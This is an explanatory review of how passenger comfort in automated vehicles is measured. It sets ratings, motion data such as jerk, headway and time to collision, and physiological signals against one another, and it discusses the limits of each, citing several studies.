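# Measuring passenger comfort in automated vehicles: ratings, motion data and the gap between them

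## What passenger comfort means and what a vehicle can record

Passenger comfort in an automated vehicle is how good or bad the ride feels to someone who is not driving. An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that a computer steers, brakes and accelerates. In the most advanced ones now on public roads, such as Waymo's taxis in parts of the United States, nobody needs to sit at the wheel. Software called the planner chooses the path and speed, which determine how hard the car brakes and how closely it follows the vehicle ahead. Researchers care about comfort largely because they expect people to avoid vehicles they dislike riding in.

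Researchers can assess the comfort of a ride by asking the passenger for a comfort rating, a report of how comfortable the whole ride or a moment of it felt. They can also compute quantities from the vehicle's data, such as its hardest braking or its smallest distance to another car. Collecting ratings takes time and volunteers, while a planner under development can drive thousands of simulated trips without passengers, so engineers rely heavily on the computed quantities. This is justified only if those quantities track what passengers feel. Devriendt, Sarrazin and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics*, argue that designing for comfort requires a thorough understanding of this relation.

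### How a passenger's position differs from a driver's

In a conventional car, drivers manage much of their own comfort without thinking about it. They ease off the accelerator when the gap ahead feels too short, and if they dislike the sideways force in a bend, they take the next one more slowly. Automation takes away this control. Elbanhawi, Simic and Jazar (2015), in *In the Passenger Seat*, described the change as a loss of driver controllability and concluded that engineers would have to reassess their comfort criteria.

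Control also lets drivers anticipate the car's motion, since they know it will slow before they press the brake. According to one theory of motion sickness, the brain predicts what the eyes, balance organs and body should sense next, and sickness follows when the sensation doesn't match the prediction. Only drivers can base that prediction on their own commands to their hands and feet. *Sick of being driven?* (Metzulat, Metz and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear difference between drivers and passengers in a survey of 3,999 people in Germany, Poland, Sweden and Spain. About 30% recalled being carsick at least once as adults, and 56% of those said they never felt sick while driving. On a scale from 0 to 10, the remembered severity in this group averaged 1.2 as drivers, 2.8 in the front passenger seat and 3.8 in the back.

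One of the main attractions of automation is that passengers can read or work instead of watching the road, but they then may not see a bend or a queue coming. In *Beyond the Seat*, Makris (2026) took 30 front-seat passengers on two ten-minute rides in ordinary traffic, one spent using a smartphone and one looking out of the window. Passengers were less aware of their surroundings when using the phone, and some said it was harder to prepare for the car's movements.

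Passengers cannot correct a driving style they dislike, and an automated car's style may be odd. *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024) reports that a cautious automated car tends to keep strictly to the middle of its lane, making frequent small corrections, and to brake for objects that pose little risk. Riders might want a brisker style when late for an appointment, but Peng finds it unclear how much control they will have over it.

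Much of this also applies to taxi passengers. *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving* (Peng, Horn and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop in which nine experts considered what is different about comfort in automated vehicles. Every term they used for comfort or discomfort in taxis, buses and trains also applied to automated vehicles. They then added others, including good communication between vehicle and rider, a match between the vehicle's abilities and the rider's expectations, privacy, and the feeling of being in control.

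### Two definitions of comfort

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of comfort. They broadly accept that it is subjective, that it depends on bodily and psychological factors, and that it arises from a person's interaction with their surroundings. They disagree on whether comfort is anything more than the absence of discomfort.

In a 2016 study of automated driving that Peng quotes, Bellem and colleagues described comfort as a state reached by "the removal or absence of uneasiness and distress". This makes comfort easier to measure, because a researcher need only look for bad moments, and a passenger who reports none counts as fully comfortable. It also suits engineering practice, which similarly treats any acceleration below a set limit as acceptable.

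Peng defines comfort in an automated vehicle as a state of ease and pleasantness, and argues that "the mere elimination of discomfort is not enough" to secure it. Its physical and psychological sides affect each other, and it changes with the rider's expectations, the vehicle's communication and the traffic. On this view, a ride without complaints may have been only tolerable, so researchers have to ask about ease and pleasantness as well as distress. A single rating at the end of the trip will not show how comfort changed along the way. Two identical movements can also warrant different ratings if the rider expected only one of them.

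The idea that comfort and discomfort are separate comes from research on chairs. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 1996 that discomfort is associated with pain, soreness and stiffness, and comfort with relaxation and well-being. Later work from the same group added that comfort drops sharply once discomfort sets in. Peng warns that sitting in an office is quite different from riding in a moving car, and the evidence from vehicles is still thin. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people over 60 after a ride around Delft in which a hidden human driver simulated the automation. They found that psychological comfort and physical discomfort can coexist. It is unclear where a passenger who feels both would fall on a single scale from uncomfortable to comfortable.

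The broader definition also has a drawback. It includes causes of comfort, such as seat design and trust, as well as a consequence, the readiness to do other things during the ride. This makes it a good checklist but a poor guide to measurement, because it does not separate comfort from what produces it. The narrower definition is easier to apply but probably misses part of what riders value. It also suits motion data better, because a sudden stop can plainly cause distress, while it is less obvious that a smooth stop causes pleasure. Metzulat and colleagues adopt a compromise from Carsten and Martens, who define comfort as a feeling of pleasantness in the absence of physiological and psychological stress.

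### The components of comfort

The planner cannot control some influences on comfort, such as the seat, the cabin temperature and the rider's privacy. Five components of comfort depend at least partly on how the vehicle moves.

Vibration is the continuous shaking that reaches the body through the seat and floor. It comes mainly from the road surface, the tyres and the suspension. Car engineers have traditionally used "ride comfort" to mean little more than vibration and noise.

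Single manoeuvres produce a different sensation, a push that presses the passenger forward into the belt when the car brakes or sideways when it changes lane. The same sensor picks up this push, which lasts a few seconds and is set by the planner.

Motion sickness builds up over time. A passenger can feel dizzy or nauseous after twenty bends even if no single bend was unpleasant, so a measure that scores each manoeuvre separately can miss it.

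Felt safety is the opposite of perceived risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems to the passenger. Perceived risk can be high even when the passenger feels no force on the body, as when a car glides smoothly to within a metre of a lorry. Makris surveyed 1,115 people in Sweden online about riding as front-seat passengers and found that feeling safe and in control was the most prominent part of comfort, ahead of bodily sensations.

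The last component is whether the driving seems natural, meaning that the car drives as a person would. Peng's simulator experiments suggest that riders do not always find a natural style comfortable.

The components of comfort can conflict. Braking earlier may make a passenger feel safer but also seem unnaturally timid, and a passenger asked to rate "comfort" has to decide how much each matters.

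### What the vehicle records

An automated vehicle measures its own motion many times a second and tracks the objects around it. These data provide two kinds of measures. Kinematic measures describe the vehicle's own motion: its speed, its forward, sideways and vertical acceleration, and its yaw rate, which is how fast it turns about a vertical axis. Proxemic measures describe its distance from other road users, lane edges or obstacles.

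Speed is distance covered per unit of time, in metres per second (m/s). Acceleration is the rate at which speed or direction changes, in metres per second squared (m/s²), and braking is acceleration directed backwards. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed (m/s³). A passenger feels steady acceleration as constant pressure from the seat, and feels jerk as a lurch when that pressure begins.

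Two further measures relate the vehicle to the one ahead. Headway is the time the following vehicle needs to cover the gap at its current speed:

headway = gap ÷ own speed

Time to collision is the time until the two would meet if both kept their present speed and course. For one car directly behind another it is

time to collision = gap ÷ (own speed − speed of the car ahead)

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 30 m behind another doing 10 m/s (36 km/h), has a headway of 30 ÷ 15 = 2 s. It closes the gap at 5 m/s, so its time to collision is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 s. The two measures reflect different dangers. If both cars drove at 10 m/s with only 5 m between them, the headway would be an alarming 0.5 s, but the time to collision would be undefined because the gap would not be shrinking.

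Suppose the faster car brakes at 2 m/s², about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. If the braking reaches that strength in 0.5 s, the jerk is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 m/s³. If it takes 2 s, the jerk is 1 m/s³. In both cases the car then keeps braking at 2 m/s² until it has slowed to the speed of the car ahead. The following comparison of the two manoeuvres ignores the release of the brakes at the end.

| | Braking builds up in 0.5 s | Braking builds up in 2 s |
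|---|---|---|
| Strongest braking | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Jerk during build-up | 4 m/s³ | 1 m/s³ |
| Time until speeds match | 2.75 s | 3.5 s |
| Gap when speeds match | 22.5 m | 19.1 m |
| Headway when speeds match | 2.3 s | 1.9 s |

The two manoeuvres have the same peak deceleration, but the one with the slower build-up has less jerk and so scores better on that measure. It also leaves the car more than three metres closer to the one in front, so a passenger who worries about distance might prefer the sharper start. The planner could avoid this trade-off by braking sooner, provided the vehicle had detected the slower car in time.

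Analysts calculate jerk from the differences between successive acceleration readings. Taking differences magnifies sensor noise, so they smooth the readings first, and the result depends on how much they smooth. It also depends on where the sensor is, since a passenger in the back does not undergo exactly the same motion as a sensor mounted elsewhere in the car.

### What the record omits

Even a precise motion record contains nothing about what the passenger expected. *Anticipatory cues can mitigate car sickness on the road* (Reuten, Yunus and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of how much expectation matters. Fourteen people sat in the back of a car with the view outside blocked while a trained driver performed scripted accelerations, decelerations and lane changes. They had no warning in one session, and in another, motors in the seat cushion vibrated about a second before each manoeuvre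 in a pattern that indicated its direction. The vibration cut symptoms of car sickness by 40%, although the driver followed the same kind of script and aimed for the same peak acceleration. Spoken cues helped less. The sample was small and consisted entirely of Volvo employees, but the result fits an earlier finding by Kuiper and colleagues, described in *Knowing what's coming*, that the same motion events made people sicker when their timing or direction was unpredictable.

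Expectation includes understanding why the car is doing something. In their study of older passengers, Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlowitz and others in which riders were more comfortable with gentler braking, but accepted harder braking once they understood that the car was giving way to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. A limit on deceleration does not take into account whether passengers understand the reason for the braking.

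Motion data also leave out what the passenger saw. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people an automated city drive in a stationary simulator and asked them to press a lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt. Roadworks on a fast road caused the most discomfort, followed by approaches to red traffic lights. Because the simulator did not move, the discomfort must have come from what people saw and how they interpreted it. The researchers suggest that at the lights, riders were unsure whether the car had detected the signal. Motion data from a smooth, timely stop would not show that uncertainty.

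The record also does not show what the passenger was doing. In the smartphone experiment, Makris found no significant difference in ratings of bodily discomfort between the two rides, yet about a third of the passengers said in interviews that they were less comfortable while using the phone. The phone's effect would not appear in a motion record, and in this case it did not appear in the bodily discomfort ratings either.

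Comfort also depends on the passenger's own disposition. All 28 people in the simulator saw an identical drive, and seven of them never touched the lever. When they repeated the drive a year later, four of those seven again reported nothing. Across the group, people who reported more discomfort than others the first time tended to do so the second time, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would mean an identical order), so the differences between people were not just noise. People who trusted automation less beforehand tended to report more discomfort, and this link was stronger than those with age, gender or yearly mileage. A formula that uses only the vehicle's motion must give all 28 people the same score, so it will be wrong about many of them however well its designers tune it.

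Average ratings are more promising than individual ones. When Beggiato and colleagues averaged the lever readings of all 28 people, the curves for the two years were nearly identical, rising and falling at the same places along the route. Something about those places reliably makes passengers as a group uncomfortable, and speeds, accelerations and distances may reflect some of it. The central question is therefore how much of a comfort rating we can infer from recorded motion, and the answer may well differ between the group average and an individual passenger.

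## How passengers' ratings are collected and what they leave out

A comfort rating depends on the ride and on when and how the researcher asks for it. Two passengers who felt the same things can produce quite different data if one fills in a questionnaire after getting out and the other turns a knob throughout the trip. Anyone testing a kinematic measure needs to know about these differences, because the measure has to match the ratings.

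### Questionnaires and fixed scales

The simplest method is a questionnaire after the ride, in which passengers typically say how far they agree with a list of statements. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people scored eight statements, such as "I would feel relaxed while being in an automated vehicle", from 1 to 5 before and after a simulated drive. Another format puts opposite words at the two ends of a line, and the passenger marks a point between them. *Bumpy Ride?* (2025), a study of how people use interactive displays in moving vehicles, scores perceived safety this way, from −3 to +3.

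Questionnaires are cheap and can cover many topics, but each answer has to summarise the whole trip. He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, warn that the answers mainly reflect recent experience and lean towards what respondents think is socially acceptable. Respondents may also misunderstand a question, or adjust their opinion to fit something they have already said or done.

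Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2022 experiment, 25 people supervised a simulated automated car on a motorway and answered the same questions before and after. Their average trust in the system rose from 6.84 to 7.92 out of 10, while their willingness to hand over control hardly changed, from 6.60 to 6.56. A researcher who had asked only one of these questions would have reported either a clear improvement or none, depending on which one.

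The car industry has a much older scale, published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. *Subjective Rating Scale for Evaluation of Noise and Ride Comfort Characteristics* (2014), usually called J1060, first appeared in 1973 as a way to rate the noise and shaking that tyres cause. The rater drives a set road course and scores each disturbance, such as a thump or a shake. According to van Elburg and colleagues, 0 to 4 means unacceptable, 5 borderline and 6 to 10 acceptable. SAE expects such ratings to remain necessary however good instruments become, because only ratings can show whether a measured difference matters to people.

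van Elburg and colleagues based their own comfort scale on J1060 but changed the labels, so that 0 meant extremely uncomfortable, 5 neutral and 10 extremely comfortable. These two sets of labels are not equivalent. A passenger on a dull but tolerable trip might reasonably give it a 7 for acceptability and a 5 for comfort, which is the same disagreement as the one over whether comfort is more than the absence of discomfort. Conditions matter as well. SAE International's *Subjective Rating Scale for Vehicle Ride and Handling* (2024), a related scale, restricts the validity of a rating to the particular manoeuvre, vehicle condition, road and weather. A 7 from one experiment is therefore not directly comparable with a 7 from another.

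### Magnitude estimation

Magnitude estimation uses a reference motion instead of a fixed scale. The researcher first exposes the passenger to this motion and gives its discomfort a number, say 100. The passenger then rates other motions in proportion, giving 200 to one that feels twice as uncomfortable and 50 to one that feels half as uncomfortable. The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed the method in the 1950s to study how sensations such as loudness grow with the physical stimulus. It suits short pulses of acceleration, which a simulator can repeat exactly.

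The numbers have no upper limit, which helps when passengers rate harsh motions. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone who has already given a 9 has almost no room left for anything worse. Because the answers are ratios, researchers usually average them with the geometric mean, which makes "half" and "twice" cancel out. If one passenger answers 50 and another 200, the geometric mean is √(50 × 200) = 100, while the ordinary mean is 125.

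People using this method favour round numbers and tend to avoid very large or very small ratios. The results also depend on the reference motion. A pulse rated 200 is twice as uncomfortable as a reference rated 100, but it may still be acceptable if the reference was barely noticeable. The method is hard to use on a real journey, where a passenger would have to remember the reference for half an hour.

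### Rating throughout the ride

Continuous input devices, such as the lever that Beggiato and colleagues used, let passengers report changes as they happen. *TRUCE-AV* (2025) describes a similar lever that records discomfort 300 times a second on a scale from 0 to 100. Passengers' opinions do not change that fast, so the high sampling rate does not make the ratings more precise.

Van Elburg and colleagues had participants rate their comfort with a knob that turns from 0 to 10, with higher values for more comfort. Participants sat in a moving simulator that reproduced a drive on a test track, including a bend and a stop. The driving was either calm or dynamic, and in half the runs a pedestrian crossed at the stop sign. The pedestrian made no significant difference to the lowest comfort rating when the driving was calm, but doubled the drop in comfort when it was dynamic, although the car braked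 in exactly the same way with or without the pedestrian. Comfort ratings also fell in the bend and under braking, then recovered.

Some participants in the same experiment did not use the knob as intended. One misunderstood it in the first round, two barely touched it until the end of the run, and another apparently turned it the wrong way during one drive. The researchers compared each person's two ratings of the same drive, using an algorithm that allows for differences in timing, and set aside those that disagreed badly. Depending on the condition, they excluded some or all of the knob data from seven to eleven of the 32 people. The remaining curves are therefore more consistent than an ordinary group of passengers would produce. They also excluded a participant whose scores seemed unrealistic and who remarked that it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian, although this is an unusual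 opinion rather than a mistake in using the knob.

People also react at different speeds, so the low points of their curves did not line up in time. When van Elburg and colleagues averaged the curves, the average therefore dipped less than the individual curves did. To measure how bad the worst moment was, researchers should find each person's minimum first and then average those minimums.

In their 2022 experiment, He and colleagues fixed a pressure sensor to the steering wheel and asked people to press harder the less safe they felt. A bar of ten lights showed how hard they were pressing. Participants practised producing given numbers from 0 to 10, then took a practice drive. This training probably prevented some of the errors seen with the knob. The finger-pressure ratings agreed well with the spoken rating each person gave after every event. But the same person gave both ratings within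 a short time, so the agreement shows consistency more than accuracy. Unlike passengers, these people were supervising the car and could brake.

### Pressing compared with a smartphone scale

In *Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Su, Brooks and Jia (2023) tested whether pressing a button is as dependable a way to rate comfort as choosing a number. Ten people sat in a stationary simulator and watched 27 videos of about 30 seconds each, in which a car accelerated, braked, wandered in its lane or stopped in front of an obstacle. After each video they pressed a button, softly for comfort and hard for discomfort, and then chose a level from 1 (comfortable) to 7 (very uncomfortable) on a smartphone. They rated every video twice. Because people differ in how hard they press, each participant first practised pressing for the numbers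 1 to 7, and the researchers fitted a curve for each person to convert force into levels.

The smartphone ratings were more repeatable than the pressing ratings and, by the study's definition, less biased. Su and colleagues measured repeatability by dividing the smaller of a person's two ratings of a video by the larger, so identical ratings score 1. The average was 0.82 for the smartphone and 0.74 for pressing. They defined bias as half the difference between the two ratings, as a share of the scale, and found 0.07 for the smartphone and 0.09 for pressing. Bias normally means an error in a consistent direction, but a passenger who exaggerated equally both times would have zero bias by this definition, so the second comparison is another test of repeatability.

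Su and colleagues then merged neighbouring levels to see whether a coarser scale would make the ratings more repeatable. The table gives the results, along with the average score someone would get by picking levels on the smartphone at random.

| Levels on the scale | Pressing | Smartphone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
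| 2 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Part of the improvement arises because random answers also agree more often when there are fewer levels. A one-point change also lowers the ratio more when ratings are low. A change from 1 to 2 scores 0.5, while a change from 6 to 7 scores 0.86. This may explain why the smartphone ratings looked least repeatable for the most comfortable videos (0.77, against 0.89 for the least comfortable).

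The experiment had only ten participants, all with an engineering background. They pressed the button only after each video had ended, so the experiment did not test rating during a ride. They also always pressed the button before using the smartphone scale, so they had already made up their minds when they picked up the phone. The result supports using the smartphone scale to rate a short episode afterwards. Su and colleagues still recommend pressing the button to track comfort from moment to moment, which the smartphone scale cannot do.

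### Inferring a time course from short clips

Continuous ratings need special equipment and training, which keeps samples small. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, tried to obtain similar detail from ordinary ratings collected online. Their 2,164 participants, all licensed drivers, watched simulated motorway scenes as seen from an automated car. In some scenes the car ahead braked hard, sometimes just after merging in front. In others a vehicle moved over from the next lane, or the automated car joined the traffic. The researchers created 105 events by varying the distances, speeds, strength of braking and other factors.

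The researchers cut each event into five or six clips of six seconds. After each clip, participants moved a slider from 0 to 10 to show how risky its most dangerous moment had felt. The researchers discarded a participant's ratings of an event if they correlated less than 0.3 with the group average for that event. This left 141,628 ratings, covering 236 hours of viewing. Each participant rated 84 clips, so a full set would have had about 182,000 ratings, and the screening removed roughly 22% of them. It would have removed careless ratings, but also ratings from people who found different moments frightening than the rest of the group did.

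A rating of 6 shows only that perceived risk reached about 6 at some point in those six seconds, and countless curves would fit that. To narrow the choice, He and colleagues assumed that risk consists of a baseline plus one or more bumps. Each bump starts at a scripted moment, such as when another car begins to brake or change lane. Its shape, a quick rise and a slower fall, comes from the finger-pressure recordings of the 2022 simulator experiment. In symbols,

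r(t) = b(t) + F[w₁k₁(t − τ₁), w₂k₂(t − τ₂), …]

where r(t) is perceived risk at time t, b(t) is the baseline, k is the shape of a bump, τ is its starting time and w is its height. F combines the bumps, either by adding them or by taking roughly the largest. The shapes and starting times are fixed in advance, so a computer only has to adjust the heights and the baseline until the highest point of the curve in each clip roughly matches the participant's rating. The researchers then rescaled the curves using separate ratings of how dangerous the four types of situation are relative to one another.

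### Peak risk and sustained risk

With a curve, He and colleagues can calculate the total and average perceived risk over the clip as well as the peak, P. The total, A, is the area under the curve, and the average is E = A ÷ T, where T is the clip's length.

Two clips from the hard-braking events had similar peaks but very different averages. In one, the automated car followed another closely throughout, and both the peak and the average were 5.41. In the other, the car ahead braked and the danger soon passed, so the peak was 5.11 but the average was 2.78. Over six seconds, the totals were about 32 and 17. A researcher looking only at peaks would treat the clips as nearly equal, although passengers in the first would have spent far longer feeling at risk.

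F, a different quantity from the F in the equation above, measures how evenly risk is spread over a clip. The researchers subtract the risk curve's lowest value from the whole curve, then divide the squared mean of the result by the mean of its squared values. If risk is at a constant raised level for part of the clip and at its minimum for the rest, F is the fraction of the clip spent at the raised level, so one second out of six gives 1/6. A flat curve has an F of 1. Excluding flat clips, the median F was 0.63 for hard braking and 0.64 for lane changes, but 0.49 when a car merged and then braked, and 0.44 when the automated car merged.

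The same slider rating can therefore correspond to different amounts of sustained risk. Among clips with an average rating of about 4, the median of E was 3.30 for lane changes and 1.97 for merging followed by braking. He and colleagues consider this consistent with duration neglect, the tendency to ignore how long an experience lasted when judging it. This interpretation seems doubtful, because they had told participants to rate only the most dangerous moment, which meant ignoring duration.

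The contrast also depends partly on the model. In the model, hard-braking events have only one bump, which starts when the car ahead brakes. A clip that ends before then will come out almost flat whatever the participant felt. It is plausible that steady, close following feels steadily risky, but the ratings alone do not show this.

### How far to trust the inferred curves

He and colleagues checked their method against the continuous ratings that 25 people had given in the simulator by pressing a sensor. They took nine events that they had not used to set the bump shapes and kept only the highest rating in each six-second stretch, plus the first and last values. The method then had to reconstruct the full 18-second curve from these few values. The mean rank correlation between the reconstructed and recorded curves was 0.72, and the typical error was 0.29 points on the scale from 0 to 10.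 The correlation was statistically significant in eight of the nine events. In the ninth, the recorded risk barely changed, so there was little variation to correlate.

This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. All nine events involved a car merging and then braking, so the test did not cover the other three types of situation. The recorded curves were group averages, which are smoother than those of individuals. The bump shapes came from the same 25 people, who had seen each situation twice, so the events used to set the shapes may have included a repeat of a test event. The test supports using the method to compare the general course of risk between events, but He and colleagues advise against using it to time a peak precisely within a clip.

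The online participants also watched videos, so they felt no braking or sideways force. They rated perceived risk, which is only one component of comfort, and absolute levels may well differ in a real car. The method also relies on a script in which the dangerous moments are known in advance. Ordinary traffic has no such script, so anyone applying the method to a real drive would first have to decide when each bump should begin.

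He and colleagues also examined which features of the traffic are associated with changes in risk. They trained a neural network to predict the inferred curves from 36 numbers describing the motion and spacing of the vehicles. On events outside its training data, the mean correlation between predicted and inferred curves was 0.81. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to see which inputs the network relied on.

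The influence of different cues on the prediction depended on whether risk was rising or falling. The researchers grouped closing speed, acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a collision as conflict cues, and speed and distance as stability cues. At medium risk, conflict cues made up 58% of the total influence while risk was rising, compared with 43% while it was steady. Stability cues had more influence when risk was falling than when it was rising, typically by about ten percentage points within the same event. Passengers may be alarmed by how fast a gap is closing and then reassured by how large it has become. If so, a formula that always gives closing speed and distance the same weights will be wrong in at least one phase.

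These percentages describe the network, though, not the participants' attention. The researchers built the curves to rise when another car brakes or changes lane. Acceleration and closing speed also change at those moments, so some of the pattern would appear even if passengers did not weigh the cues differently. Continuous ratings from real rides would be a better test.

### Ratings as a noisy yardstick

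Engineers usually validate a kinematic or proxemic measure by correlating it with passengers' ratings. A weak correlation may be due to a poor measure, unreliable ratings or both. The reliability of ratings is the correlation between two sets of ratings of the same rides. If the errors in the ratings are random, even a perfect measure cannot correlate with the ratings more strongly than the square root of their reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, the highest possible correlation is about 0.71.

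Averaging over many passengers raises this ceiling. It would be about 0.98 for the average of 25 equally reliable raters with independent errors. This is one reason measures tend to agree much better with group averages than with individual ratings.

People also use scales differently, so two passengers who feel the same may give a 6 and a 4. Ratings alone therefore can't show whether people felt differently or used the scale differently. In the 2022 experiment, experienced drivers gave lower risk ratings than less experienced ones for comparable events, and either explanation could account for this. Researchers can subtract each person's average rating to correct for differences in scale use, but this also removes any real differences in how comfortable people were on average.

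Averaging does not remove errors that passengers share, and memory is a likely source of these. Classic experiments cited by He and colleagues show that people who look back on an experience give great weight to its most intense moments and little to its length. Kolff, Venrooij and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Motion Incongruence Ratings in Closed- and Open-Loop Urban Driving Simulation*, studied ratings of how badly a simulator's motion matches that of a real car. They found that the highest point of a continuous rating correlated 0.94 with ratings of single manoeuvres, but only 0.69 with ratings of the whole drive. If comfort works similarly, a measure of the worst jerk could predict passengers' ratings of a manoeuvre much better than their ratings of a trip.

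Rating comfort can change what passengers notice. Someone using a knob to record their comfort has to keep checking how they feel, whereas an ordinary passenger may be reading or half asleep. Instructions also have an effect. Partway through their experiment, van Elburg and colleagues falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. One participant then found the dynamic driving style more aggressive than before, and was surprised to learn that the drive was identical.

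Ratings may be least reliable for the smoothest rides, which are the ones engineers most want to produce. *Reliability and Models of Subjective Motion Incongruence Ratings in Urban Driving Simulations* describes an experiment with 60 people in which ratings of the simulator's motion became less reliable as the motion improved. The participants were not rating comfort, but the same could easily happen with a smooth automated ride, because passengers would have few bad moments to agree on. Comparing two good planners would then require many more passengers than comparing a good one with a bad one.

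## Skin, heart, eye and face signals as measures of comfort

Sensors can track a passenger's heartbeat or sweating throughout a ride, even while the passenger is reading, without researchers having to ask questions. Passengers also find it hard to change these reactions to please a researcher. However, researchers still need comfort ratings to learn what a change in heartbeat means, so errors in the ratings can carry over into any measure they build from the signals.

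### What each signal records and how fast it responds

Skin conductance is how easily a weak electric current passes through the skin, usually between two fingertips. It rises when sweat glands become active. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls these glands involuntarily. Researchers split the signal into a slowly drifting level and short responses, which typically begin one to five seconds after an event but also occur without one. Scharringa (2025), in *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, gives typical rates for responses without an event of three a minute at rest and twenty a minute during high arousal. At the higher rate, the four-second period in which a researcher would look for a response to braking contains 1.3 responses on average, even if the braking causes none.

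Heart rate is the number of beats per minute, and heart rate variability is how much the time between beats changes. A common measure of variability is the root mean square of successive differences:

RMSSD = √(mean of (next interval − current interval)²)

If three successive intervals between heartbeats last 0.80, 0.84 and 0.79 s, the differences are 0.04 and −0.05 s, and their root mean square (RMSSD), a measure of heart rate variability, is about 0.045 s. Stress and mental effort usually raise heart rate and lower variability. An alarming moment may last only about ten beats, so variability is an unreliable measure of it.

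Pupils widen with mental effort and emotion, but their size depends mainly on the light. People blink less when watching something closely. They normally blink about once every four seconds, so a short event contains too few blinks to measure the rate reliably.

Cameras can record the face 25 or more times a second. Some software measures individual muscle movements (action units), such as pressing the lips together. Other software classifies the whole expression as an emotion, such as fear or happiness.

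Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's electrical activity with little delay. *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that used them to identify drivers' intention to brake 420 milliseconds after an emergency began. The paper itself uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which estimates changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain using light. fNIRS equipment is easier to wear and less sensitive to movement, but its signal is slower because blood flow lags behind brain activity.

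### Why arousal is ambiguous

Most of these signals reflect arousal, which is how alert or agitated someone is. A common model of emotion describes each feeling by its arousal and pleasantness. Fear and excitement are both high in arousal but differ in pleasantness, which skin conductance does not measure. A passenger who enjoys a fast bend may therefore sweat as much as one frightened by it.

Mental work has similar effects. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, Radhakrishnan found that short skin conductance responses correlated with people's discomfort ratings during automated driving, but also varied with their workload. Pupil size gave similar results. Motion sickness may also change skin conductance. Scharringa lists five studies that found a link and one that did not.

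Knowing the driving situation helps in interpreting these signals. If skin conductance rises while the gap to a lorry is shrinking, fear is a reasonable guess. But that guess relies partly on the vehicle's own data, so it is important to ask how much the bodily signal adds.

### Pupils, blinks and heartbeats behind a truck

In *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018) tested several signals in one deliberately unpleasant situation. Forty people aged 25 to 84 sat in the driver's seat of a stationary simulator whose pedals and steering wheel did nothing. The simulated car approached a truck at 100 km/h while the truck was travelling at 80 km/h. The car began to brake only 9 m away and came within 4.2 m. Each person experienced this six times over two sessions, and participants pressed a lever to report discomfort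 in 208 of the 240 approaches. The researchers compared the signals during the periods of reported discomfort, which lasted about eight seconds on average, with those from the ten seconds before and after.

| Signal | Expected change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Wider | Wider, even after a correction for light |
| Blinks per second | Fewer | 0.25 before, 0.17 during, 0.37 after |
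| Heart rate | Faster | Slower |
| Heart rate variability | Lower | Lower |
| Skin conductance at the wrist | Higher | Almost no change |
| Upper body | Moves back | Moved back |

A simple rule that treated a fast heartbeat as a sign of discomfort would have mistaken the slower heartbeat here for a sign of comfort. Beggiato and colleagues suggest that the heart slows when people prepare to act. Their participants may have been ready to brake even though the pedals did not work, and someone in the back seat might react differently. But in the 2022 experiment by He and colleagues, in which people supervised the car and could brake, heart rate rose during risky events.

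The eye results come from fewer than 70 of the 208 periods of discomfort, because the researchers used the eye tracker in only one session and people with spectacles could not wear it. The skin conductance result is also weak evidence, because the sensor was in a commercial wristband and the outside of the wrist is much less sensitive than the fingers. *Physiological correlates of discomfort in automated driving* (2019), from the same project, also found no significant link between skin conductance and discomfort, according to Scharringa. Both papers involved 40 people aged 25 to 84, so they probably share participants. By contrast, Scharringa reports that *Measuring Drivers’ Physiological Response to Different Vehicle Controllers in Highly Automated Driving* (Radhakrishnan, Merat and Louw, 2020) found more skin conductance responses per minute when its 24 participants pressed a discomfort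 button more often.

Van Elburg and colleagues summarise other results from the German project, which cover more situations. Pupils, blinks and heart rate variability changed when the car closed in on a vehicle ahead, met a fast vehicle at a junction, approached a red light or joined a fast road. These signals did not reveal discomfort that developed slowly and lasted a long time.

A real-time detector could easily have the same weakness. Because people's heart rates and pupil sizes differ so much, Beggiato and colleagues propose comparing each signal with the same person's values a few seconds earlier. If someone had been uneasy for five minutes, those earlier values would already reflect the unease, and the comparison would show no change. *Detection of Discomfort in Autonomous Driving via Stochastic Approximation* describes an attempt to combine the signals by re-analysing the project's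 data. Combining them may reduce false alarms, but it will not help detect discomfort that builds slowly if every signal has the same kind of baseline.

### The same braking with and without a pedestrian

In the knob experiment by van Elburg and colleagues, described earlier, a crossing pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort when the driving was dynamic but made no significant difference when it was calm. The car stopped at the same place in every drive, marked by a stop sign, and the pedestrian changed only how long it stood still. No measure of the car's motion during the approach could therefore account for the pedestrian's effect.

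Van Elburg and colleagues explain the result by the consequences of failing to stop, since hitting a person is much worse than overshooting a line. The dynamic style also left less margin, because time to collision fell faster and reached a lower value before the car stopped. Some participants said that watching the calm car brake in good time for the pedestrian had increased their trust.

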